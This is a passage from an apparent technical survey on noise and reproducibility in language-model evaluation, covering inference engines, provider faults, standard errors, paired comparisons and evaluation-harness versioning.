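Changing the engine seldom changed how the models ranked. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models finished in the same order as with Transformers. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA-Diamond, where the DeepSeek model moved ahead of Qwen3 4B by one question. But most of the models' scores were far apart, so this result is weak evidence about models with similar scores.

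### Engines, benchmarks and settings together

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an engine's effect depends on the model, the benchmark and the generation settings. They ran three small models on six benchmarks, four of factual knowledge and two of social bias. They ran each model through five programs: Hugging Face's library called directly, two layers built on it (Hugging Face's "pipeline" and LangChain), vLLM and Ollama.

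The study used four modes: temperature zero, random sampling with the same settings everywhere, settings matched only on maximum answer length, and each program's defaults. The table shows the average difference from the direct Hugging Face results at temperature zero, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
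| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Masoudian and colleagues attribute LangChain's 4.9-point difference on Llama to how it prepares prompts, since it used the same weights and underlying engine as the direct calls. They attribute vLLM's difference on Qwen to its separate code for calculating attention.

Qwen's repetition penalty may be another explanation for the difference between its Hugging Face and vLLM results. The paper lists a penalty of 1.1 among Qwen's published settings, which the Hugging Face library applies by default and vLLM did not. The paper doesn't mention setting the penalty in its description of the temperature-zero runs. vLLM matched Hugging Face almost exactly on Llama and Gemma, whose published settings have no penalty. In the second mode, which set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average difference on factual benchmarks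 fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points.

Differences were larger with default settings, partly because the defaults vary so much between programs. vLLM stopped an answer after 16 tokens and Hugging Face after 20, while Ollama set no limit. Masoudian and colleagues calculate that the engine itself accounts for about 39 percent of the variance between programs under default settings. If the repetition penalty did differ at temperature zero, some of that 39 percent also comes from a setting users could have matched.

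The study was meant to test whether these differences change conclusions, but it measured how many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It calls a case severe if more than 5 percent of a benchmark's answers changed in this way. On MMLU, this happened in 14 of 16 combinations of program and mode for Llama, nine for Qwen and four for Gemma. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average score, and the study doesn't report whether any model overtook another. Pape and colleagues' comparison is therefore better evidence about rankings, although neither study included a model above 30 billion parameters.

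### When someone else runs the model

Users usually cannot see which engine, settings and hardware a provider uses. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test of gpt-oss-120b by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company averaged 32 runs of a mathematics competition for each provider, and the averages still differed noticeably.

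Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through a range of providers, four times each, and found that every model's results differed between providers. It considers the provider the largest source of variation in access to a model, and it identified several faults.

| Fault | Where Epoch AI found it |
|---|---|
| Refused requests because of rate limits | Several providers, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
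| Empty or cut-off answers below the length limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| A lower length limit than advertised | Providers including SiliconFlow and Cerebras |
| A reasoning setting that did not arrive correctly | gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, through OpenRouter |

OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to many providers. Because of the last fault, gpt-oss-120b performed the same on Bedrock whether the user asked for low, medium or high reasoning effort. Someone who used only Bedrock might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

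Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, so its comparison of providers measures the reliability of the service as well as the quality of the answers. It normally makes sure that no failed requests remain in the scores it publishes on its own site. The gpt-oss-120b model needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI excluded providers with lower token limits.

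Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3. New models often have bugs that developers fix later, and Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the possible causes. A provider that copied a faulty template on release day could keep using it after the developer corrected the original.

A provider may also serve a quantised model, with its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights themselves, so changing the engine cannot undo it. The effect on scores depends on the model, the task and the particular quantised copy, as Verma's opposite HumanEval results for Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B suggest. Verma also found that quantisation can change which sub-networks process a token in mixture-of-experts models.

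Users can't easily tell from outside whether a provider has quantised a model. According to Epoch AI, the available detection methods require a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's engine, and control over settings such as the random seed, which some providers don't offer.

Routing services can also make results hard to reproduce, because they may send requests for the same model to different providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British political manifestos. They show that results can vary between providers even with open weights and a temperature of zero. Fixing the provider removes this source of variation, but readers can use the same provider only if the paper reporting the results names it.

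### How developers check providers

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, publishes a test called K2 Vendor Verifier. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other providers, and compares how often the model calls a tool and whether those calls follow the required format. These checks are sensitive because one misplaced marker in a chat template can make a tool call unreadable. But a provider that passes could still cut off long answers or give worse answers to math problems.

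The interface can affect a model's score even on the developer's own service. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points lower on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the standard interface that most providers copy from OpenAI than through MiniMax's own.

A developer's own service is the natural reference, but evaluators may not want to send it private test questions. Epoch AI's alternative is to try other providers until one reproduces a known score. This takes a lot of time and money, and a new model may have no independent score to reproduce.

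## When is a difference between two models larger than the noise?

A difference between two scores is usually convincing if it is more than about twice its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. It is harder to decide which kinds of chance the standard error should cover. A score could have come out differently for at least four reasons, even with the same prompt, software and hardware.

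| What could have been different | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|
| The questions in the benchmark | Calculate it from the marks for each question |
| The answers the model happened to sample | Run the benchmark again |
| The checkpoint the team scored | Score neighbouring checkpoints |
| The random seed that trained the model | Train the model again |

Which sources of noise matter depends on the claim. If a team wants to know which of two checkpoints does better on a particular set of questions, the only noise comes from sampling the answers. If it wants to know which checkpoint is better at the subject, the choice of questions adds noise too. A claim that one training method beats another also has to hold for other checkpoints and other seeds. The usual error bar covers only the noise from choosing questions and sampling answers.

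### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. Let p be the share of that supply that the model would answer correctly. Each question then earns a mark of 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of a mark, which is its average squared distance from p, is

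p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). The accuracy is the total mark divided by n, which divides the variance by n², so

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 77 percent on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or 3.0 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 71 to 83 percent.

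Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A score of 70 percent has a standard error of 8.4 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 3.6 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and 1.4 points on 1,000 questions.

The formula is for answers scored 0 or 1. When answers can earn partial credit, it tends to overstate the error, and Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used it for such benchmarks. The formula also assumes that questions are drawn at random, but people who build benchmarks choose them deliberately, so the standard error can't show how well a score would carry over to questions of a different style.

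### Questions that come in groups

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for questions in the same group:

(grouped standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

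Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks for two different questions in one group, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The products roughly cancel if marks within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as a single question if its marks are always identical. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Grouped error |
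|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

By this measure, DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A team that used the ordinary formula, which treats every question as independent, would report an error bar a third of the correct width.

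### Several answers to each question

Running a benchmark again produces new answers but no new questions, so it can remove only part of the noise. Let x be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, and K the number of answers it gives to each question. Then

variance of the score = (variance of x between questions + average of x(1 − x) ÷ K) ÷ n

The first term comes from the choice of questions in the benchmark, and rerunning the benchmark does not reduce it. The second comes from variation in the sampled answers. In one of Miller's examples, the questions are spread evenly in difficulty, from those the model never gets right to those it always does. The first term is 1/12, and the second is 1/6 when K is 1. The resulting standard errors for a benchmark of 198 questions are below.

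| Answers per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 |

Treating ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent results gives a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure.

When the answer is a single token, such as a letter, a team can score the model by the probability it assigns to the correct token. This removes sampling noise without reruns.

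Lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect as averaging repeated runs. At temperature zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it got it right 60 percent of the time when sampled, and always gets it wrong if that rate was 40 percent. If difficulty is spread evenly across questions, the score at temperature zero has the same variance as a single sampled run, and reruns can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected accuracy, which rises from 67 to 75 percent in another of Miller's examples.

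### Two checkpoints on the same questions

Suppose checkpoint A scores 70 percent and checkpoint B scores 72 percent on the same 1,000 questions. They disagree on 100 of them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 40 |
| A wrong | 60 | 240 |

Someone who has only the two scores must add their variances, as if each checkpoint had answered its own set of questions. The standard error of the difference is

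√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000) = 2.0 points

Someone who has the marks for each question can do better by analysing the differences directly. The difference is +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 900. Its average is 0.02 and its average square is 0.1, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The standard error of this paired comparison is

√(0.0996 ÷ 1,000) = 1.0 point

B's lead of two points is therefore one standard error in the unpaired comparison and two in the paired one. Even the paired result is borderline, because if the checkpoints were equally good, the 100 disagreements would be like fair coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 60 would occur 5.7 percent of the time.

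Pairing helps because both checkpoints tend to miss the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 412 questions instead of 100, and the paired standard error would also be 2.0 points. Pairing should help most with closely related models, such as two checkpoints from one run. It requires each model's marks on every question, which is one reason olmo-eval stores them alongside the standard errors it reports. When developers publish only averages, readers can make only the unpaired comparison.

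### The smallest difference a test can detect

A test that avoids false alarms can still miss real improvements. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an evaluation would find, by convention, 80 percent of the time.

To keep false alarms at 5 percent, a team accepts a measured difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors to pass this test 80 percent of the time, because 80 percent of measured differences are higher than the true difference minus 0.84 standard errors.

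| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Minimum detectable effect | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Chance of detecting a true two-point gain | 17% | 52% |
| Questions needed to detect it 80% of the time | about 8,100 | about 1,950 |

A test this weak also exaggerates the improvements it finds. Only measured differences of about four points or more pass the unpaired comparison, so a true gain of two points can pass only when chance makes it look about twice as large.

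Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. In another example, the smallest difference that a 198-question test such as GPQA-Diamond can detect is about 13 points with one answer per question, 7.5 with ten, and 6.6 with unlimited answers. GPQA-Diamond is therefore poorly suited to separating models a few points apart.

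### How much a score moves between neighbouring checkpoints

None of these formulas covers the choice of checkpoint. While a 1B model was finishing its training, its ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues use this kind of movement to judge which benchmarks are useful during development, with three definitions:

- **Noise** is the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints of a run, divided by their average.
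- **Signal** is the gap between the best and worst of a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's average score.
- **The signal-to-noise ratio** is the first of these divided into the second.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints requires no extra training, whereas measuring the effect of a seed means repeating the whole run. To test whether checkpoint noise could be used in place of seed noise, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoint noise therefore helps identify which benchmarks are sensitive to the seed, at least at that size. The correlation doesn't show that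 the two kinds of noise are equally large.

The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often results from small models led to the same choice of training data as results from 1B models, with an R² of 0.63. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this. The next table gives the ratio for the four sizes of OLMo 2.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
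| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

TriviaQA did best at every size above 1B. HellaSwag became less useful as models grew, while MBPP was almost useless at 1B and moderately useful at larger sizes. The signal in this table comes from groups of at least eight models by various developers, so it partly reflects differences other than training data.

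A ratio that looks high can still be too low to distinguish similar models. If eight models were spread evenly between the best and worst scores, a ratio of 7 would mean that adjacent models differed by only one standard deviation of checkpoint noise. GSM8K's ratio at 32B is slightly below 7.

A larger benchmark isn't necessarily less noisy. A language model wrote about 30,000 multiple-choice questions using a method called AutoBencher, and this set had more checkpoint noise than 300 questions from ARC-Easy. Most benchmarks improved as they grew to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that.

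### Which changes led to better decisions

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of raising the signal-to-noise ratio. Switching the metric to bits per byte had the largest effect. For models with 1 billion parameters, it raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. It also made the rankings of small models agree more often with those of larger models on 90 percent of the benchmarks.

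Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints helped less. It raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for the average of all 30 benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, the change was mostly about one percentage point or less, and sometimes negative. The method needs no extra training but requires scoring more checkpoints.

They also kept only the parts of a benchmark with the highest ratios. With 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, the share of correct decisions rose by 2.6 percentage points, though dropping the other 41 also changes what the benchmark measures. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be there by chance.

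### Small mathematics tests

Reasoning models are often tested on mathematics competitions with very few problems. On AIME 2024, a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open-weight models 20 times each on AIME 2024, on AMC 2023 (40 problems) and on MATH500, changing only the random seed for sampling answers.

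They report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest in their main results is 9.0. Even so, two runs of one model can easily differ by more than the improvement a paper reports.

The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They followed this rule when evaluating models that other teams had built from DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The scores are averages of ten runs, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation of a single run.

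| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 79.5 ± 5.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 ± 4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

The standard error of a ten-run average is about a third of the figure after the ± sign. Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, so it could easily be chance. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on competition benchmarks. DeepScaleR gained about eight points on each AIME test, which is roughly three standard errors or more.

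Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They interpret the smaller gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL on AIME 2025 as a sign of overfitting to AIME 2024. Their figures for FastCuRL don't show this clearly, because its gains of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025 differ by only about one standard error. That standard error accounts for variation in the sampled answers but not in the choice of 30 problems, so the true uncertainty is larger. If problem difficulty were spread evenly, as in Miller's example, a score on 30 problems would have a standard error of at least 5.3 points, however many times the model answered them.

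The same noise can look like an effect of hardware. The researchers ran one model on five computing clusters, and its AIME 2024 average varied by up to eight points. With a standard error of two points on each average, chance would typically produce a gap of four or five points between the highest and lowest.

### Training the model again

Each model in that table comes from one training run. A different training seed might have produced a better or worse model from the same method, and rerunning the benchmark can't measure that variation.

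Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, tried to separate training noise from evaluation noise in OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project that trains agents. Three reinforcement learning runs started from the same 8B checkpoint and used the same training tasks, but differed in which step the team exported and, in one case, in the learning rate. Agents fix bugs in real software on one of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, and complete tasks on a command line on the other two.

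| Training run | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | OpenThoughts-TBLite, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| Different exported step | 35.7 | 19.3 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| Different learning rate | 31.3 | 15.4 | 12.4 | 19.7 |

The averages span 2.0 points and have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Based on the standard errors that Raoof and colleagues report for the individual scores, evaluation noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so little of the variation is left to attribute to training noise.

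Raoof and colleagues also evaluated the main checkpoint twice. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks. They conclude that most of the variation on single benchmarks comes from evaluation, and that their training method is reproducible to within about two points.

With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. All three runs also shared the same earlier training, so they don't measure the effect of changing the seed at that stage. The deliberate changes in step and learning rate, however, may have added variation that changing the seed alone would not.

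The two-point spread still helps interpret the project's other results. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of tasks for reinforcement learning. The best averaged 21.7 and the second 17.4, a gap of more than twice the spread. The other six lie between 14.1 and 16.2, so their order could easily change if the team retrained the models. Relying on one run is also risky. On Terminal-Bench, the main run scored 13.5 and beat Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a competing model that scored 13.1, but neither of the other two runs would have.

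### Many comparisons at once

The 5 percent risk of a false alarm is for a single comparison. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons.

Eight models make 28 pairs, so the correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors. In the paired example above, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 2.8 to about 4.0 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, applied such a correction to a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

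Development teams face the same problem when they choose among many options. To choose tasks for an earlier stage of training, Raoof and colleagues ranked 95 sources, with one training run for each, and built their final dataset from the top four. The first and last sources clearly differ, since they led to scores of 32 percent and zero on the SWE-bench tasks. But the fifth source was left out even though it scored only 0.06 standard deviations below the fourth on the combined measure.

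Sarkar ranked models by how consistently they extract a prompt's structure, and the full table shows how such uncertainty affects each model's rank. A consistency of 1 means that repeated runs always listed the same parts. The last column gives the share of resampled rankings in which each model kept its rank.

| Rank | Model | Prompts | Consistency | Kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
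| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

Only the bottom two places in the ranking are firm. The measure is strict, because a model that moves by one place counts the same as one that moves by five. Some of the apparent gaps also come from comparing models on different prompts. The two MiniMax models are 0.26 apart in the table, but both were perfectly consistent on the only two prompts they both completed. The two gpt-oss models shared 18 prompts, and on those the smaller model was clearly more consistent, by 0.38.

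The ranking also depended on how Sarkar combined repeated measurements. Some model-prompt pairs had results from more than one round of testing. Giving priority to the earliest round, instead of the one with the largest time budget, changed the scores of four models and the ranks of three. Both rules are defensible, and resampling the prompts would not have revealed the effect of this choice.

Sarkar did not correct for the 28 possible pairwise comparisons among the table's eight models, and instead recommends classifying models as clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent or undetermined. Most of the eight are undetermined.

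## What can an evaluation harness guarantee?

A harness writes the prompts and grades the replies, but the replies come from a model, an inference engine and hardware that it mostly doesn't control. It can therefore guarantee more about the prompts and grading than about the score. The table lists the guarantees a team might want from a second run, from weakest to strongest.

| What stays the same | What the team has to fix |
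|---|---|
| Items and prompts | Task version, dataset revision, data-processing libraries, chat template, the seed that picks worked examples |
| Marks for saved answers | The answers themselves, the answer key, the version of the scoring code |
| Score, within a tolerance | Items, prompts and scoring code, plus the weights, generation settings and engine defaults |
| Every output token | All the settings behind the score, plus the engine version, the type and number of GPUs, and the order of addition |

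### The same items and prompts

In EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a task's configuration file can include a version number, which the harness's *Your First Task* guide tells contributors to increase with every breaking change. The file must name a dataset but doesn't have to pin it to one revision. The extra loading arguments that could do this are optional and, according to the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*, empty by default. If a team doesn't pin the dataset, the questions can therefore change unnoticed, as they can in olmo-eval.

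The LM Evaluation Harness fixes its random seeds by default, including the one for choosing worked examples. It records other details without fixing them. According to its *Entry Points* page, the results include the code commit, the model arguments, the batch size, the device, and information about the tokenizer and the software environment. Users have to rebuild that environment themselves.

Inspect Evals is a repository of benchmarks for Inspect, created by the UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Its *Task Versioning* requires a two-part version label, such as "3-A", on each of its more than 200 tasks. The number goes up when a change makes scores incomparable with earlier ones, for instance a new prompt, a different dataset or a bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when users have to call the task differently.

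Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an old version of a task, using MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, as its example. GPT-4o won medals in 18.2 percent of competitions with version 3-A and 31.8 percent with version 4-B. The guide attributes the increase to a longer time limit, but the gap is about one standard error in an unpaired comparison, so these two runs don't show that the longer limit raised the score. The change in time limit is still a good reason for a new version number.

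The guide also states that results are comparable when two logs share a version number. That holds only if the maintainers noticed every change that mattered. HELM offers a further check by saving one file with the settings of the run, another with the items used, and a third with every request and response. These files let someone find out that the items changed, though they can't prevent it.

HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* explains how to rerun a specific version of a public leaderboard from its original list of runs. Rerunning it may get harder as the surrounding software changes. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and volunteers now maintain the code as best they can.

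### The same marks for saved answers

Once a model's answers are saved, a team can score them again without rerunning the model. The same scoring program should give the same scores every time, unless it uses a language model as a judge or has some other random step.

A harness's scoring code can change between versions. Stanford CRFM's *Releases* for HELM list a new default metric for GSM8K, which compares the final number in the reply with the answer key. The LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* describes a new scoring pipeline in version 0.5. Such a rewrite does not necessarily change any scores, and a team can check by running both versions on the same saved answers. Biderman and colleagues recommend sharing a task's configuration file and the version of the library that ran it.

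The harnesses differ in whether they save answers by default. Inspect's *Log Files* explains that Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates, and the log holds each item's input, output, target and score. HELM also saves every response. The LM Evaluation Harness saves answers by default when run through its Python function, but its *CLI Reference* shows that command-line users have to ask for them. The default matters because a team rarely knows in advance which run it will need to rescore.

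Inspect can apply a new scorer to an old log. According to Inspect's *Scoring Workflow*, it saves the new scores to a separate file by default, which preserves the original result. Inspect warns users to rescore only logs they trust, because the command runs code named in the log. This limits how useful rescoring is to outsiders who want to check a stranger's results.

Saved outputs let a team change only some evaluation choices without rerunning the model. If a log contains the log-probability of each answer text, the team can switch from raw sums to a length correction. Switching from the completion format to the lettered one requires a new run, because the log has no outputs for the lettered prompt.

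### The same score within a tolerance

To get a similar score from a new run, a team also has to match everything that shapes the model's answers, including the inference engine. The LM Evaluation Harness lets users choose among several engines. EleutherAI treats Hugging Face's library as the reference, acknowledges that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that library's, and provides a script for comparing the two.

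*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining more than 70 benchmarks in Inspect Evals. The maintainers test each new implementation by running a leading model on part of the benchmark. They expect its score to be within 5 percent of the reference result, a tolerance they had to choose themselves. Larger deviations are fairly common because papers often omit details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint. The reference code can also have bugs, so a mismatch doesn't show which implementation is wrong.

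Cost makes the test less reliable. Contributors run the whole dataset when they can, but they often run only a random 10 to 20 percent of it, or as much as $100 will buy. A 20 percent sample of GPQA-Diamond is 40 questions. If the tolerance means five percentage points and the reference score is 70 percent, a correct implementation would fall outside that range more than 40 percent of the time because of which questions were sampled. A faulty implementation could also pass by chance.

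Agent benchmarks need a different check because they are often small and an agent may complete none of the tasks. A score of zero could mean that the tasks are hard or that a tool is broken, so contributors read the logs for obvious faults. Reviewers also look for evidence that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks.

Automated tests cover custom tools, scoring programs and access to datasets. People had to run the broader checks by hand and repeat them whenever an implementation changed. Abbas and colleagues describe this work as a substantial burden and want to automate it. A benchmark that passed its checks when it entered the repository is therefore not guaranteed to stay correct.

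### Checking a harness against published scores

In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) checked a harness they had reimplemented for diffusion language models. These models start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. The researchers tested four models from other teams and compared the results with 18 scores those teams had published. The median difference was about two points, but two scores differed by more than 13.

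| Model and benchmark | Published | New score | Differences in the published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 57.9 | 44.5 | Random sampling, no stop sequences, a separate program to clean up the code |
| Dream-Coder-7B, MBPP | 75.9 | 62.4 | 378 problems instead of 500, no worked examples |

The two MBPP scores come from different sets of problems. In the new tests, Dream-Coder-7B scored 65.1 on MBPP+, which applies stricter checks to the 378-problem set. It scored lower on the full 500 problems, even with looser checks, so the smaller set is probably easier and may account for much of the gap.

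LLaDA-8B's developers had used the settings most similar to the harness's, and all four new scores for the model were within two points of the published ones. This is good evidence that the harness works on those benchmarks. A low median difference alone would be weaker evidence, because it could hide a serious fault in one task.

The choice of settings also affects the paper's own comparison. After training on 50 billion tokens, dQwen3.5-9B scored 64.0 on HumanEval, which is 19.5 points above Dream-7B when both were run with the new settings, but only 6.1 above Dream-7B's published score. Xue and colleagues deliberately used one procedure for every model, which makes the test easier to repeat but may put models tuned for other settings at a disadvantage.

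### Identical outputs

A harness has the least control over the exact wording of an answer. Its seeds fix random choices but not rounding, which can vary with batch size. In the LM Evaluation Harness, a user can let the program pick the largest batch that fits in memory, so the same command may use a different batch size on another GPU and produce different text.

Someone who needs identical outputs has to use the same engine and hardware, and either keep the batches the same or turn on batch-invariant inference if the engine supports it. A container can preserve the software versions but not the GPU.

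Storing a model's responses for reuse is another way to get identical outputs. The LM Evaluation Harness offers this so that users can resume an interrupted run. A second run that takes every answer from the store will match the first, but it tests only the prompts and the scoring, because the model doesn't run again. A team that wants to measure repeatability should start with an empty store.

### What an item-by-item rerun of HELM found

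Batzner and colleagues' comparison with Stanford's official HELM records shows how these guarantees fail in practice. They ran Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on fourteen benchmarks, for 42 combinations of model and benchmark. After converting both sets of results to a common record format, they matched items by a hash, a short code computed here from the text of the prompt and the first correct answer. They then counted how many matched items had equal marks. Two different answers can earn the same mark, so the count doesn't measure whether the outputs were identical.

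The items matched in 39 of the 42 combinations. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from pairs of product listings. Both sides had used the same source files and random seed and numbered their 1,000 examples the same way, yet they had no examples in common. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs with pandas, a data-processing library, and then samples rows by position. The newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different pairs.

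Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM in both software environments. The environment with pandas 2.0.3 reproduced the official examples, and the one with pandas 2.3.3 reproduced the local ones. Matching examples by number would have compared scores for unrelated questions without any warning. Pinning the library versions would have prevented this, whereas pinning only the task version and seed would not.

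The largest disagreement among the matched items was on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a set of reasoning problems in plain English. On this benchmark, the stop sequence, a line break, had left Pythia's official answers empty. Both runs used that stop sequence, temperature zero and a limit of 20 tokens, but the official settings didn't specify who would run the model. Batzner and colleagues inferred from the old software that HELM had sent the requests to the provider Together AI. The local run used Hugging Face's library, where the replies evidently didn't start with a line break.

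On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of marks agreed for each model. HELM runs this benchmark at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is expected. If a model has probability p of earning a given mark in each run, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two runs agree on a question when both succeed or both fail. If the probability of success is 4 percent on every question, two independent runs will agree about 92 percent of the time, nearly always because both fail. Agreement is higher for the same average success rate when questions vary in difficulty. High agreement on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a rerun was close to the original.

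Chance may not explain all of the disagreement on WikiFact. The settings specified five answers to each question. The local record contains all five, but the official record contains only one. One metric gives credit if any answer is right, so the local run had more chances to succeed, and averaging more runs would not remove that advantage.

Several other combinations had small disagreements, mostly involving Pythia. Spot checks of HELM's files found real changes in the answers, but the files didn't show whether the cause was numerical precision, the tokenizer, a different copy of the weights or something else.

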